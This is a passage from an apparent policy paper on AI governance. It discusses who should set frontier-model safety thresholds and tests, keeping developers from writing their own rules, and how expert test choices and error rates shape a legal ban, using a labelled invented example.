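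| The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, with advice from the institutes | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

These ratings are the paper's own judgments, based on reasons rather than measurements. ISO and IEC score low on responsiveness because they normally revise a standard only every five years, although a committee can start a revision sooner. They score high on legitimacy because their AI committee had 39 participating members in 2024, including Brazil, India and Rwanda.

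The paper gives the job of setting safety thresholds to the group with the least legitimacy, on the grounds that like-minded countries have similar values and a similar appetite for risk, so they can agree more easily. That is practical, but people in Brazil or India would also be exposed to a pandemic that a poorly tested model helped to start, and their governments would have had no part in setting the thresholds. It would be easier to justify having the institutes write a shared test, which other countries could use with stricter limits of their own.

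The proposal also depends on political support that can disappear. Most institutes would need wider mandates and more staff, and the American one, now called CAISI, still relies on developers' cooperation.

### Keeping developers from writing their own rules

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write that "the laboratories being judged must not write the rules". The remark comes in a short passage on competition, and their main subject is who has authority to stop a dangerous project. They want each developer to name the people who can do so, and they want outside supervisors to be able to halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability.

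They argue most clearly against self-written rules when they discuss safety reviews. They propose publishing how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A developer that controlled the figures could start counting the build time late or define the review so narrowly that it finished on time. They therefore want an independent body to specify beforehand what a complete review must contain, much as medical researchers record what will count as success before a trial begins.

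In an appendix, Rosenbacke and colleagues outline an independent body of five to seven members serving fixed three-year terms, with no seat for any laboratory or fund it judges. A levy would pay for the work, and no contributor could provide more than 20 per cent of the money. The body would judge whether companies had given checkable answers about who controls their systems and publish its reasons, which is a narrower job than setting safety standards. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

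Excluding developers could produce bad tests, because their staff know most about how to bring out a model's hidden abilities. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a supervisor would depend on laboratories for access and expertise. They also want developers to write and publish the first version of the rules for what must be complete before the next model goes ahead. Brundage is more comfortable with industry writing the standards. He suggests that a private organisation such as the Frontier Model Forum could keep them close to daily practice, while federal fines would give companies a reason to comply.

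The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because developers can explain to a committee why a test would fail without having a vote on the result. But if only they understand the test, they will keep most of their influence even without a vote.

### Whether technical and value questions can be separated

Most of these proposals assume that experts can settle technical questions and leave value judgments to someone else. For frontier models, a public body would decide how much risk is acceptable, and experts would decide how to test for it. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows why this division is difficult.

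Suppose a legislature bans the release of any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and leaves the test to experts. Developers submit 100 models. Twenty of them have this ability, but nobody knows this. The test scores each model out of 100 for how much help it provides. A model passes if it scores below the pass mark, so a lower pass mark is stricter.

| Test protocol (invented figures) | Pass mark | Dangerous models that pass, of 20 | Harmless models held back, of 80 |
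|---|---|---|---|
| Two days of simple prompting | 50 | 8 (40%) | 4 (5%) |
| Twenty days with tools and further training | 50 | 2 (10%) | 12 (15%) |
| Twenty days with tools and further training | 40 | 1 (5%) | 24 (30%) |

The law is the same in all three cases, but eight, two or one of the dangerous models reach the public, depending on which protocol the experts choose. In practice, then, the experts decide how well the ban works, though the legislature may believe that it settled the question of values by banning dangerous models.

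Lowering the pass mark from 50 to 40 stops one more dangerous model but also holds back 12 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if one dangerous release is worse than 12 unnecessary delays. Most people would probably accept the delays to prevent a pandemic, but they might not accept them to stop a model that writes convincing scam emails. Experts can estimate both kinds of error, but they aren't trained to judge how many delays are justified to prevent one dangerous release.

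Some choices are purely or almost purely technical. If a new protocol caught the same dangerous models but held back six harmless ones instead of twelve, at no extra cost, everyone should prefer it whatever their values. Experts can look for such improvements on their own, but they need public instructions when reducing one kind of error increases the other, or when a better test costs much more.

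A legislature could give those instructions by limiting the error rate directly, for example by requiring that no more than 5 per cent of dangerous models pass. Only the strictest option in the table meets that limit. The experts would then have to find the cheapest test that also meets it and holds back the fewest harmless models.

They would still have to prove that the test meets the limit, which requires models already known to be dangerous. Suppose they had 20 such models and the test caught them all. A test that missed 14 per cent of dangerous models would still catch all 20 about 5 per cent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). To be equally confident that the miss rate was no higher than 5 per cent, they would need about 59 known dangerous models and no misses (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). Few such models exist, and building more would create its own risks. Somebody would also have to decide how much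 doubt to accept, which is another judgment about risk.

Even ordinary product standards contain choices of this kind. Chiara Giovannini of the consumer group ANEC told Galvagna about an international standard on how hot the surfaces of household appliances may get. ANEC presented evidence from burns specialists that existing temperatures were unsafe, but industry representatives preferred to keep them. Giovannini believes this was because safer materials cost more. This is one participant's account, but setting any such limit requires a judgment about how much extra cost is justified to prevent burns, which temperature measurements alone cannot settle.

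A public body can therefore narrow the experts' discretion but not remove it. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude the same about their own proposal: "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". Experts should have to state their choices and what those choices imply, so that someone with public authority can reject them.

### Dividing the work between them

In one workable division, a legislature, or a regulator acting on clear instructions from one, would set the acceptable level of risk and the tolerable error rates. An expert board would write the test and report the test's estimated error rates, how uncertain those estimates are, and what a stricter version would cost. The regulator would then adopt the test or send it back with reasons, as FERC does with NERC's electricity standards. Developers would give evidence to the board but not vote.

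David Filip, who led an international working group on trustworthy AI, told Galvagna that this order is backwards. In his view, experts must define a quality such as robustness and then work out how to measure it before a law can sensibly require a certain level of it. A number chosen too early could be meaningless, but without one, companies will choose the level themselves until the science matures. A provisional limit with a set date for review therefore seems better. Officials may resist even that, for the same reasons companies avoid publishing a number.

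Deadlines would help only if something happened when the board missed one. The Commission can replace late harmonised standards with common specifications, but it is not required to and has not done so. A law could make the fallback automatic by giving temporary force to the best protocol already published. But developers would delay the new test if the fallback were lenient, and their critics might delay it if the fallback were strict. The regulator would also have to choose the best protocol in advance, which could start the same argument earlier.

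If the board published its reasons, outsiders could see whether it had rejected a stricter test because the test was unreliable or because it was expensive. But Manheim and colleagues warn that publishing a test's questions can damage the test if they end up in training data. The board could keep the questions secret, provided the regulator let a few independent experts see them.

Somebody must also check whether each company has met the requirement. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Berendt and colleagues recommend compulsory independent audits, repeated as systems change, with a role for affected communities and a way for people to seek redress. Two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain business from such a rule. There may not be enough qualified auditors, and relying on licensed verifiers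 would again create the problem of companies paying the people who judge them.

Expiry dates could prevent old tests from staying in use only because no one reviewed them. A test protocol might lapse after 18 months unless the board renewed or replaced it, while the limit on risk stayed in force until a public body changed it. If the limit expired too, a failure to update the test would also remove the protection. But a developer that dislikes a test could still gain by delaying its replacement, and if the old test continued in the meantime, the expiry date would have little effect.

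A law could instead require developers to justify each release to the regulator until a new test was ready. Article 55 already requires something similar of providers that follow neither the code nor a harmonised standard. Having to justify each release would give developers a reason to want the new test quickly, but the regulator would need enough expert staff to judge every release without an agreed test.
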